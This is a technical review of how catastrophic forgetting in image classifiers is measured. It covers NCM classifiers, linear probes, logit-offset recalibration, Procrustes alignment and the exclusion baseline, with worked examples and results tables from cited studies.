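The following example shows how NCM accuracy can fall even when the features lose no information. Suppose an old task has two equally common classes and two features, x₁ and x₂. The class means differ by d = (2, 0), and both classes have Gaussian noise with covariance 0.25 times the identity, so the standard deviation is 0.5 in every direction. The NCM boundary runs halfway between the means, 1 unit from each. NCM classifies an image correctly unless noise moves it more than 2 standard deviations towards the other class, so accuracy is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. No linear classifier does better, because the noise is the same in every direction.

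Now suppose later training changes the features as follows:

x₁′ = x₁ + 3x₂ and x₂′ = x₂

This is a *shear*. It leaves the difference between the means at (2, 0), because the two classes have the same average x₂. But x₁′ now contains three times the noise of x₂ as well as its own, which raises its variance from 0.25 to 0.25 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.5. The new covariance matrix is

Σ′ = [2.5, 0.75; 0.75, 0.25]

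with a semicolon between the rows. NCM still separates the classes by x₁′ alone. The boundary is 1 unit from each mean, as before, but the standard deviation is now √2.5, or 1.58. Accuracy falls to Φ(1/√2.5) = Φ(2/√10), about 73.6%.

The best linear rule still scores 97.7%. Its weight vector is Σ′⁻¹d = (8, −24), which points in the same direction as (1, −3), and

x₁′ − 3x₂′ = x₁

so it recovers the original first feature exactly. For two classes with a shared covariance, the general formulas are

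NCM accuracy = Φ( ‖d‖² / (2√(dᵀΣd)) )

best linear accuracy = Φ( ½√(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) )

An invertible linear change of the features can raise or lower the NCM score, but it doesn't change the best score a linear classifier can reach. If training reversed the shear, NCM accuracy would rise by 24 points without the network having learned anything about these classes.

Standardising each feature separately does not restore NCM's accuracy. After rescaling, the class means still differ only in x₁′, so NCM keeps the same boundary and the same 73.6% accuracy. The problem is the correlation between the two features, which LDA corrects for. Something similar could happen in a real network if a new task depended on a property that varies within the old classes, such as background colour. Training might amplify that property and mix it into features that used to separate the old classes cleanly.

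### Neural collapse

At the end of ordinary training, NCM and the network's own head usually agree. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven datasets and continued training after the networks classified every training image correctly. They found a pattern they call *neural collapse*, in which the features of each class gather ever more tightly around the class mean. The means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, and each weight vector in the head aligns with the mean of its class.

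It follows that the head chooses the nearest mean. Let μ be the common centre and mₖ = μₖ − μ. The squared distance from an image to mean k is

‖φ(x) − μ‖² − 2 mₖ · (φ(x) − μ) + ‖mₖ‖²

If all the mₖ have the same length, only the middle term differs between classes, and the nearest mean is the one with the largest mₖ · (φ(x) − μ). A head with weights proportional to mₖ and matching constants ranks the classes in the same order. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the head and NCM disagreed fell towards zero as training continued. Members of the group told AIhub in *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that the features of test images also gather around the means, but much more slowly.

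*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists clean labels and training beyond zero error among the conditions for neural collapse. Language models trained to predict the next word do not normally meet these conditions, because different words can follow the same context.

Once training moves on to other classes, it no longer maintains this pattern for the old ones, and the head and NCM can differ from each other and from a linear probe. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* that all three scored 94% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. After the network was trained with random labels to remove one class, the head scored 0% on that class, NCM 80% and a probe 92%.

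Neural collapse also affects comparisons between checkpoints. Right after training on a task, the features of each class may form a tight, round cluster, which NCM classifies well. If these clusters later become elongated, NCM accuracy can fall, as in the shear example, even if a linear probe separates the classes as well as before.

### NCM and the trained head during learning

When a network starts a new task, its accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply, a drop called the *stability gap*, and then partly recovers. In *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024) used NCM to find out whether the backbone or the head causes this drop. They divided CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, which has larger photographs, into five or ten tasks each. They then trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for 100 passes on each task, while rehearsing on a store of 2,000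 old images. After every pass, they classified the test images with both the trained head and NCM, using the same features.

NCM's old-class means were computed in two ways, from the stored images alone and from all the old training images. The second version is the more accurate test of the features, but it can't be used with a method that has discarded its old data. The size of the gap is the largest drop in accuracy on an old task during new training, as a percentage of the accuracy just before the drop, so a fall from 60% to 30% counts as 50%. The table shows this drop and the final accuracy over all tasks, averaged over three runs.

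| Dataset and number of tasks | Drop: head | Drop: NCM, stored images | Drop: NCM, all images | Final: head | Final: NCM, stored images | Final: NCM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5 | 54.0% | 23.9% | 13.9% | 25.5% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 63.0% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 31.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet100, 5 | 61.6% | 29.9% | 28.8% | 40.5% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet100, 10 | 49.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 32.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |

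When the class means were computed from all the old images, NCM accuracy dropped by between a quarter and a half as much as the head's. Łapacz and colleagues conclude that the head causes most of the stability gap, and describe the rest as an upper limit on the backbone's share. The backbone's actual share could be lower for two reasons. NCM can lose accuracy when the old classes only change shape, and they did not fit a linear probe, which would have detected this. They also made both classifiers choose among all classes seen so far, and accuracy falls as the number of classes grows, even if the backbone does not change.

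The result also held for networks that started from pretrained weights. On photographs of aircraft, the drop was 62.2% with the head and 23.0% with NCM using stored images. On birds, where the head was more stable, the drops were 20.9% and 14.7%.

SS-IL, a training method that limits the head's bias towards recent classes, brought the head's final accuracy close to NCM's. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the head reached 31.8% and NCM 31.1%, although the head's temporary drop was still larger, at 36.1% against 21.1%. Much of the ordinary head's final deficit therefore seems to come from this bias. The bias cannot explain all of it, because NCM also did better when both classifiers were restricted to the classes of the image's own task.

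### NCM compared with a linear probe

With ten classes and 512 features, NCM uses 5,120 numbers and a linear probe uses 5,130, so the probe is hardly any larger. NCM averages each class separately, while a probe adjusts all its weights together to separate the classes. *Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (2020) points out that this lets logistic regression give more weight to useful features and less to others, which NCM cannot do.

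| | NCM | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Can work with one to five per class | Gains more from additional labels |
| Tuning | Feature normalisation only | Penalty strength, scaling and convergence |
| Variation between training samples | Lower, since it only averages | Higher when labels are scarce |
| Typical failure | Misses separable classes whose clouds are long, tilted or split | Fits chance patterns, or stops before a good fit |

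Hou and Sato compared a linear classifier with NCM on tasks with five unfamiliar classes from miniImageNet. With one labelled image per class, the linear classifier scored 54.5%, NCM on raw features 46.4%, and NCM on normalised features 59.6%. With five images per class, the scores were 76.5%, 74.0% and 77.1%. Normalised NCM did at least as well as the linear classifier, although the linear classifier was trained for a fixed 100 steps and might have improved with more careful fitting. *Diversity with Cooperation* (2019) also found that, with five labels per class, a more complex classifier was about as accurate as NCM, which scored 77.3%. NCM is still a common baseline for such small samples. *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses it with one, two and four labelled images per class.

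With more labels, the probe can separate classes in arrangements where NCM fails. Hou and Sato note that NCM works well if each class forms a single round cloud. Suppose half of the cats are tightly clustered around (−3, 0.5) and half around (3, 0.5), while all the dogs are tightly clustered around (3, −0.5). The horizontal axis separates cats from dogs perfectly. But the mean of the cats is (0, 0.5), where there are no cats. The cats on the right are about 3 units from that mean and only about 1 unit from the mean of the dogs, so NCM misclassifies them. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, NCM scores 75%, while a well-fitted probe scores 100%.

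Computing both scores at every checkpoint is therefore useful. If NCM accuracy falls while the accuracy of a well-fitted probe stays level, the old classes have changed shape or position but are still linearly separable. Adding LDA helps narrow down the cause. If its accuracy also stays level, a change in the shared covariance probably explains the fall in NCM accuracy. If LDA accuracy falls too, the classes may have split into several groups or developed different shapes, which a single covariance matrix cannot describe.

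## Recalibrating the output before calling it forgetting

Recalibration methods differ in how much of the readout they refit. The more they refit, the less we can infer about the network's own head from a recovery in performance.

### Three levels of recalibration

An offset adds the same number to the logits of a whole group of classes, so the order of the classes within the group stays the same. If accuracy recovers, the head could still distinguish the old classes from one another but had scored the whole group too low. A single number cannot encode differences between individual classes, so almost none of the recovery comes from information in the images used to choose the offset.

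One way to recalibrate the output is to replace the head with a nearest-class-mean (NCM) classifier that uses newly computed class means. If accuracy on the old classes recovers, this shows that their features still lie around separate centres, even if the head's weights no longer match those centres.

A new linear head is a linear probe over the same classes, and much of its accuracy may come from the labels used to train it. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a new head scored 45.1% on a class the network had never trained on.

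For a network with 100 classes and 512 features, the three levels compare as follows.

| Correction | Numbers refitted | Old-task labels needed | What a recovery shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1 | None or a few | The head still ranks the old classes correctly among themselves |
| New class means | 51,200 | A few per class | The old classes still lie around separate means |
| New linear head | 51,300 | Many per class | Some linear classifier can still separate the old classes |

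A new linear head can reproduce both smaller corrections, the offset and the nearest-class-mean (NCM) classifier, because an offset changes only the head's bias terms and NCM is also linear. But new class means do not always do better than an offset, since the original head may still classify well where NCM fails because the features of each class form a long, tilted cloud.

The choice of images for refitting also matters. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that when a network keeps training on a small store of old images, the features of those images gather so tightly around the class means that many different boundaries classify them perfectly. Most of these boundaries misclassify other images of the same classes. A head refitted on only the stored images can therefore fail even though the classes are still separable.

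Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, object to head-only corrections as a remedy for forgetting because these corrections do not address the effects of drift in the backbone. This limitation is useful for diagnosis, since a correction that cannot change the features can only recover accuracy that the features already support.

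### Fine-tuning on half the classes

Zheda Mai and colleagues applied an offset and NCM to the same networks in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (NeurIPS 2024). They took a classifier pretrained on many classes and *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, on images of about half of those classes, in a new style. They then tested it on images in the new style from all the classes, both the *fine-tuning classes* and the *absent classes*, which it had not seen since pretraining.

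Their largest experiments used a ResNet-50 that had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, mostly from photographs. ImageNet-R shows 200 of these classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-S shows all 1,000 as sketches. They also used Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles, and eight datasets from the VTAB collection. For VTAB they fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text.

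Fine-tuning raised average accuracy across ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S from 23.5% to 81.3% on the fine-tuning classes, but lowered it from 23.8% to 3.5% on the absent classes. Cheng-Hao Tu and colleagues, who had studied the same setting earlier, regarded this drop as catastrophic forgetting.

### Which group, and which class within the group

Mai and colleagues located the damage by splitting the network's prediction into two parts. Let S be the set of fine-tuning classes, U the set of absent classes, and zⱼ the logit of class j. The network gives an absent class c the probability

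p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / (Σ_S exp(zⱼ) + Σ_U exp(zⱼ))

Multiplying and dividing by the sum over U gives

p(c | x) = [Σ_U exp(zⱼ) / (Σ_S exp(zⱼ) + Σ_U exp(zⱼ))] × [exp(z_c) / Σ_U exp(zⱼ)]

The left bracket is the *group probability*, the probability that the image belongs to any absent class. The right bracket is the *within-group probability*, the probability of class c if the image belongs to an absent class.

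Adding an offset γ to every absent logit multiplies each exp(zⱼ) in U by exp(γ). This factor cancels in the within-group probability, so the offset cannot correct the choice of class within a group. The offset does multiply the odds in favour of the absent group by exp(γ), so it can correct the choice of group.

Suppose an image shows an absent class, and the network gives that class a logit of 5, another absent class 3, and a fine-tuning class 7. The network wrongly predicts the fine-tuning class. The absent classes' group probability is only 13%, but the within-group probability of the correct class is 88%. Adding an offset of 3 to the absent classes' logits changes the three logits to 8, 6 and 7, so the network now predicts the correct class. The group probability rises to 76%, while the within-group probability stays at 88%.

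If the other absent class had a logit of 6 instead of 3, no offset would help, because the offset raises both absent classes equally and the wrong one would stay ahead. An offset can also cause new errors. If an image of a fine-tuning class has a logit of 9 for the correct class and 7 for an absent class, an offset of 3 raises the absent class to 10, above the correct class.

On ImageNet-S and Office-Home, fine-tuning damaged only the network's choice of group. Mai and colleagues tested the choice within the group by restricting the fine-tuned network's own head to the absent classes. Under this restriction, accuracy on ImageNet-S rose from 29.6% before fine-tuning to 55.2% afterwards. On Office-Home it rose for all six pairs of old and new styles, from an average of 71.5% to 73.7%. But the group probability fell sharply during fine-tuning, and the largest logit for most absent-class images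 belonged to a fine-tuning class.

The way the head trains helps explain this. When the network trains on an image x from a fine-tuning class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the weight vector of an absent class c is

p(c | x) φ(x)

Each step moves the weights of every absent class away from the same feature vector, though by different amounts. Mai and colleagues found that the absent classes' weight vectors changed in very similar directions. For images of absent classes, the logit of the correct class and the highest logit among the other absent classes both fell, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

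The weight vectors of the fine-tuning classes also grew longer, but the angles between weights and features contribute to the bias too. A classifier that gives all weight vectors the same length still scored only 3.8% on the absent classes of the two ImageNet datasets, against 3.5% for the ordinary head.

### Choosing the offset

Mai and colleagues estimated the offset in two ways without using any images of the absent classes. To compute the *average logit gap*, they subtracted the average logit of the absent classes from the average logit of the incorrect fine-tuning classes for each training image, then averaged the differences over all the images. In the pretrained network, incorrect classes in both groups had logits of similar size, so the average difference after fine-tuning estimates the offset.

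For *pseudo cross-validation*, they recreated the problem within the fine-tuning classes. They fine-tuned a copy of the pretrained network on some of these classes, treated the rest as absent, and looked for the offset that balanced the network's accuracy on the two sets. They repeated this with three splits and applied the offset they found to the real fine-tuned network. As an upper bound, they also tuned the offset on the test images.

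The table gives accuracy when the network chooses among all classes, averaged over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S.

| | All classes | Fine-tuning classes | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 23.5% | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 43.3% | 81.3% | 3.5% |
| With offset from average logit gap | 55.9% | 80.3% | 30.5% |
| With offset from pseudo cross-validation | 57.1% | 60.1% | 54.0% |
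| With offset tuned on test data | 60.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 71.1% | 72.4% | 69.8% |

Both estimated offsets raised absent-class accuracy above its level before fine-tuning. The remaining gap to 69.8% does not measure forgetting, because the network in the last row was trained on the absent classes in the new style.

The offset tuned on test data gave the best overall accuracy, but the one chosen by pseudo cross-validation gave higher accuracy on the absent classes. A larger offset always raises accuracy on absent-class images and lowers it on the others. With a large enough offset, the network would never choose a fine-tuning class. Absent-class accuracy after an offset therefore means little without the accuracy on the other classes.

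Mai and colleagues also plotted the two accuracies against each other for every possible offset and measured the area under the curve. Fine-tuning increased this area from 0.083 to 0.439 on the ImageNet datasets and from 0.499 to 0.632 on Office-Home. This comparison is fairer than the table because it applies offsets to the pretrained network too.

A badly estimated offset can make a bias look like forgetting. On Office-Home, absent-class accuracy fell from 65.5% to 22.4%. Estimating the offset from the average logit gap brought accuracy back only to 44.9%, and pseudo cross-validation brought it to 63.1%, while an offset tuned on test data brought it to 66.9%. On VTAB, pseudo cross-validation chose too large an offset, which raised absent-class accuracy from 39.1% to 67.8% but lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%. In a test for forgetting, researchers can usually avoid such errors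 by choosing the offset on labelled validation images of the old classes.

### New class means after fine-tuning

Mai and colleagues also tested the features without the head. For each version of the network, they computed NCM means for all classes from held-out images in the new style. The table shows NCM accuracy on the absent classes.

| | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
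| Before fine-tuning | 32.5% | 73.7% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| After fine-tuning with the head frozen | 36.3% | 69.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the features for classes it did not include. A short derivation suggests how. Consider a simple network whose features are z = Ux, where U is a matrix. One step of gradient descent on N training images xᵢ changes the features of an absent-class image x to

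z − (η/N) Σᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xᵢ. The training images most similar to x have the largest products xᵢ · x, so they have the most influence on how its features move. A sketch of a wolf, for instance, would move much as sketches of dogs do. This helps if the new style affects similar classes in similar ways.

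When the head was frozen, as Tu and colleagues had recommended to preserve the relationships between absent classes, NCM accuracy on those classes fell by 4.2 points on Office-Home. Mai and colleagues suggest that training always pushes down the absent classes' logits, and that with a frozen head it can do so only by changing the features. Recomputing the class means did not undo this damage, though training a new linear head might have if the classes had only changed shape in feature space.

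### Limits of the experiment

Mai and colleagues tested the networks only on images in the new style, before and after fine-tuning. The pretrained network was poor at recognising sketches and paintings, so seeing more of them could improve it considerably. That improvement could hide a loss of what it had learned about the absent classes from photographs. The rise in NCM score from 32.5% to 50.5% must include some new learning, and it does not show how much of the old learning remains. Measuring that would require testing both versions on the original photographs.

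Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025) report in *Proxy-FDA* that fine-tuning a large pretrained vision network on one task often makes it much worse at recognising concepts from other tasks. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that most methods of fine-tuning CLIP on satellite images of ten types of land use left it less accurate on unrelated datasets, including ones of everyday objects and traffic signs. The comparison used CLIP's own output, so readout misalignment may explain part of the drop.

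With stochastic gradient descent, the results on Office-Home held across a wide range of learning rates and penalties on large weights. Adam and other adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, did clearly worse at high learning rates and about as well at low ones. The benefit also shrank when the fine-tuning classes were few or closely related. For example, fine-tuning on sketches of dogs or other animals helped less with sketches of televisions and trucks than fine-tuning on a random mix of classes.

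The averages also don't hold for every dataset. On Flowers102, a VTAB dataset of flower species, NCM accuracy on the absent classes fell from 92.1% to 88.5%. Accuracy with the network's own head, choosing only among absent classes, fell from 74.1% to 71.4%. Neither an offset nor new class means would fully restore performance on this dataset, and Mai and colleagues did not try a new linear head.

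On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the two measures gave different results. Accuracy among the absent classes with the network's own head fell from 33.9% to 27.3%, a drop that no offset could reverse. NCM accuracy on the same classes, choosing among all of them, barely changed, from 32.0% to 31.8%. Most likely, the features still separated these classes about as well as before but no longer matched the head. Mai and colleagues attribute the poorer result on this dataset to differences between its training and test images, which came from different periods.

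### Replications and counterexamples

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, updated a pretrained network as new labelled images arrived from wildlife cameras and tested each version on the next period. On 50 cameras, an offset for rare and absent species raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 83.7%. This closed about half of the gap to a network trained on images from every period, which reached 87.0%. Jeon and colleagues chose the offset that performed best on this test, so 3.9 points is an optimistic estimate of the gain.

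Deng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Replay Preserve?*, used an offset to find out which losses in continual learning are mere bias. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with DER++, a method that stores a few old images together with the logits the network gave them at the time. Later training pushes the network to reproduce those logits, including the ones for classes it had not yet learned when it stored the image. Deng and colleagues altered this procedure in two ways:

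- They stopped matching the logits of classes learned after an image was stored. This allowed those classes' logits to rise on old images.
- They kept the stored values for the classes already known, but swapped them among the incorrect classes within each task.

After training, they added the same offset to the logit of every class in the last task. They used 500 images withheld from training to choose the offset that made the average predicted probability of the last task equal to its share of the classes. The table shows by how many points each alteration lowered final accuracy, compared with unaltered DER++.

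| Alteration | Cost before offset | Cost after offset |
|---|---|---|
| No matching for later-learned classes | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Swapped values for known classes | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Almost all of the larger loss was bias, while the smaller loss hardly changed. When the network chose only among the classes in an image's own task, swapping the values lowered accuracy by 12.4 points, whereas dropping the matching raised it by 5.0. The size of a drop in output accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an offset can repair. The remaining 4.0 points may not be lost from the features either, since a new head might recover some of them.

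The number of offsets can also change the conclusion. When Deng and colleagues fitted a separate offset for each task, the networks without the matching were 2.4 to 3.0 points more accurate than those with it, across three versions of the backbone. The offset also shrank the lead of one training method, ER-ACE, over plain replay of old images from 12.8 points to 0.3, while DER++ kept a lead of 5.7 points.

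Results with new class means and new linear heads are mixed. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports nearest-class-mean accuracy between 88.0% and 91.2%, with a decline of about 3 points from the peak on one dataset of 348 classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that pretrained networks lost almost none of their linear separability, even with very few old images replayed. Networks trained from random weights lost more. Mai and colleagues used only pretrained networks, so their findings may not extend to networks trained from scratch. In *Lost or Hidden?*, realigning the features with a linear map fully recovered the lost accuracy for only one training method, LwF, which trains a network to preserve its earlier outputs.

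## Measuring the change over a sequence of tasks

A probe score describes a single checkpoint, so researchers measure forgetting by comparing scores for the same old task at several checkpoints. The result depends heavily on which earlier score they use as the baseline. Research groups have run similar experiments on image networks and reached opposite conclusions about whether features are forgotten, and much of their disagreement comes from using different baselines.

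### The drop in probe accuracy

Suppose a network trains on tasks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a researcher saves a checkpoint after each one. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j of a probe refitted to the features of checkpoint i. The change in probe accuracy on task j after n more tasks is

a(j + n, j) − a(j, j)

so a negative value is a drop. Scoring the network's own head instead of a probe gives the change in output accuracy.

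Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020) already used the term "representational forgetting" in *What Is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*. In a workshop paper, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Davari and Belilovsky proposed measuring it by the drop in probe accuracy. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) applied the idea in a large study, *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*.

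### Small drops in the features

Davari and colleagues tested sequences of 2 to 200 image tasks. Each task had its own head, so the network chose only among that task's classes. They focused on plain fine-tuning, in which the network trains on each new task with no method for reducing forgetting of the old ones. The table shows results for the first task in four of their sequences.

| Sequence and network | Output accuracy just after the first task | Output accuracy after the later tasks | Probe accuracy after the later tasks |
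|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in 2 tasks, ResNet | 85% | 63.6% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet, then birds, VGG-16 | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, then indoor scenes, VGG-16 | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-100 in 10 tasks, ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |

On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was 85.8% just after the first task, so it fell by 5.7 points, while output accuracy fell by more than 20. Nearly all of the drop in probe accuracy was in the last of the network's six blocks of layers. In the first five, probe accuracy changed by little more than a point in either direction.

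Earlier researchers studied the same two-task sequence with *centred kernel alignment*, an index that equals 1 when two sets of features have the same arrangement. The index fell to 0.22 in the network's last block, which they took as a sign of severe forgetting. But it ignores only rotations and uniform scaling, not other linear changes, so it can fall sharply even when a linear probe loses little accuracy.

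The probe also changed the ranking of training methods. After training on ImageNet and then indoor scenes, LwF kept 11.7 points more output accuracy on ImageNet than plain fine-tuning did, but its lead in probe accuracy was only 1.6 points. Making the ResNet-18 four times wider raised its final output accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task only from 20.8% to 21.2%, but raised its probe accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%.

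Davari and colleagues concluded that under plain fine-tuning, features often "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information". Their numbers support this if the question is only whether a new head could restore most of the old accuracy. But they did not measure probe accuracy on each task before the network trained on it, so the study can't show how much of the final accuracy came from that training.

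Some of Davari and colleagues' results suggest that training on other tasks contributed to probe accuracy on the first task. They also trained networks with a *supervised contrastive* loss, which makes the features of images from the same class more similar. In long sequences, probe accuracy on the first task initially fell, then levelled off or rose, although the network saw no more images from that task. They describe the rise as positive backward transfer, in which later tasks improve the features for an earlier one.

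In their online experiments, the network learns from a stream of images. A ResNet-18 had an output accuracy of only 18.6% on the first task just after training on it, yet a probe reached 39.8% on that task at the end of the sequence. Part of this difference may arise because the probe could train on the task's images for longer than the head had. Still, the probe's accuracy is more than twice what the network first reached, so it is hard to describe as retained knowledge.

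### How much of the misalignment is a simple movement

Anthes and colleagues attributed most of the lost accuracy to misalignment. They trained a small four-layer convolutional network first on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Every task had its own head. They repeated the experiment five times, assigning classes to tasks at random.

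To find out whether the features had kept their arrangement and merely moved as a whole, they used *Procrustes alignment*, which finds the rotation, shift and uniform scaling that best carry one set of points onto another. It needs features of the same images at both checkpoints. Let each row of the matrix Z′ be the features of one image just after the network learned the task, and each row of Z the features of the same image later. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, the method finds the scale s and the rotation R that minimise

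‖sZR − Z′‖²

The solution comes from a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition. Writing ZᵀZ′ = UΣVᵀ gives

R = UVᵀ and s = trace(Σ) / ‖Z‖²

where R may also include a reflection. Adding back the old average puts the features where the original head expects them, and the researcher can then score that head without changing its weights.

Procrustes alignment preserves angles and the ratios between distances, so it can repair only misalignment that leaves the arrangement of the features intact. In the cat and dog sketch, it would undo the 90-degree turn and restore the original head to 100% accuracy. It could not undo the shear in the NCM example, which stretched round clouds into long ones. Such distortions explain why alignment in the experiment by Anthes and colleagues closed only about half the gap between the original and refitted readouts.

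Widening the last hidden layer reduced the drop that remained after refitting, the misalignment, and the distortion that Procrustes alignment could not repair. It did not affect how well the network learned each task at first.

A later paper from the same group, *Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023), explains why the original head can fail after a small movement of the features and survive a large one. It separates the directions in feature space that affect the head's logits from those that do not. A head for ten classes computes ten weighted sums, so with 512 features, at most ten independent directions affect the logits, and movement along the other 502 or more leaves every logit unchanged. The size of a change in the features is therefore a poor predictor of how much output accuracy will drop. Some training methods that protect old tasks restrict movement in all directions.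 Restricting the directions that do not affect the logits makes new tasks harder to learn and gives the old ones no extra protection.

A refitted probe can use all 512 directions, so its accuracy depends on everything in the features that helps separate the old classes, including features the network learned from other tasks. Anthes and colleagues saw this effect when their refitted readouts improved on tasks the network had not yet trained on.

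### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues replied that a drop means little without the gain that came before it. They define the *relative forgetting* of task j after n more tasks as

(a(j, j) − a(j + n, j)) / (a(j, j) − a(j − 1, j))

The ratio is the accuracy lost since the network finished training on the task, divided by the accuracy gained during that training. A value of 0 means the network has kept the whole gain, and 1 means accuracy is back at its level before the task. The ratio can exceed 1 if later training also removes useful features that the network had before the task.

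The following numbers are invented, for a task with five classes.

| | Before the task | Just after it | Later | Gained | Lost | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 60% | 75% | 62% | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Output accuracy | 20% | 78% | 27% | 58 | 51 | 88% |

Forgetting is about four times as large at the output as in the features when measured in absolute terms (51 points against 13), but the two losses are almost equal in relative terms.

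The difference arises because output accuracy and probe accuracy start at different levels. Before the network trains on a task, that task's output head has random weights, so output accuracy is 20%, the chance level for five classes. The probe trains on labelled images of the task at every checkpoint, so it can already use features the network has learned elsewhere. If earlier tasks have taught the network to detect fur and wheels, a probe can separate dogs from lorries before the network has trained on either. Training on the new task can then raise probe accuracy by only a few points, so only those few points of gain can be lost later.

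Hess and colleagues tested this on MiniImageNet, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes. They split the classes at random into 20 tasks of five, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 tasks in turn, and held out the last. The network made 50 passes through each task's data, with no protection against forgetting. They repeated the experiment with five different splits. When they scored a task, both the head and the probe chose only among that task's five classes.

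For most tasks, relative forgetting was close to 1 both in the features and at the output. The first few tasks were exceptions. For the first task in particular, relative forgetting in the features levelled off after one or two new tasks and stayed well below 1, while at the output it continued to rise.

Because relative forgetting is a ratio, it is less precise when the gain is small. A MiniImageNet task has 500 test images. If each score in the table came from a separate set of 500 images, the standard error would be about 19 percentage points for the probe's 87% and about 4 for the output's 88%. Using the same test images for every score and averaging over several networks both reduce this error.

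The ratio becomes unusable when the gain is close to zero. Hess and colleagues had this problem with Barlow Twins, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. Training on any one task improved the probe only slightly, and the relative forgetting curves were unstable.

### The exclusion baseline

The first task needs a different comparison, because its starting point for relative forgetting is an untrained network. While training on the first task, the network also learns to detect edges, colours and simple shapes, which it could learn from almost any set of photographs. Training on later tasks reinforces these features, so probe accuracy on the first task remains well above its starting level even if the network loses everything specific to that task.

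Suppose a probe on the first task scores 40% with random weights, 75% after training on that task and 62% at the end of the sequence. Accuracy has fallen by 13 of the 35 points gained in training, so relative forgetting is 37%, which suggests that the network has kept most of what it learned. But if a network that never trained on the first task also reached 62%, training on it would no longer give the original network any advantage.

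Hess and colleagues made this comparison, which they call the *exclusion baseline*, separately for each task j:

EXC(i, j) = a(i, j) − a₋ⱼ(i, j)

Here a₋ⱼ is the probe accuracy of a network trained on the same sequence without task j. Both probes train on the same labelled images of task j, so the difference isolates the effect of training the backbone on them. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the first nine tasks.

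| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after training on it | 23.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| At the end of the sequence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

On average, the lead fell by about 93%, from 15.4 points to 1.0. The first task, which had seemed to resist forgetting best, ended with almost no lead. The network could also have learned from the other tasks whatever had kept the first task's probe accuracy high.

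A small trace may remain, since all nine final leads are above zero. But their standard errors range from 0.4 to 1.5 points, and Hess and colleagues consider them too uncertain for a firm conclusion. The nine estimates also share the same fully trained networks, so they are not independent evidence of retention. The full network had slightly more training in total, which could explain a small lead.

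Hess and colleagues repeated the main experiments, replacing the linear probe with a classifier that assigns each image to the most common class among its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space. The scores were lower but followed the same pattern. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, though some effects were somewhat smaller.

With LwF, the lead on the sixth task stayed clearly above zero until the end, so this control can detect task-specific knowledge when a network keeps some.

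A lead of zero has two possible explanations. The network may have lost what it learned from the task and learned equivalent features later. Or it may have kept the original features, while the control network learned the same ones from other tasks. In both cases, the full network has no advantage left over from the old task, which is what counts as genuine forgetting here.

Some researchers still use the absolute measure without a control. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. Output accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, while probe accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8%. They conclude that the network retains 76% of the information and has mainly lost access to it.

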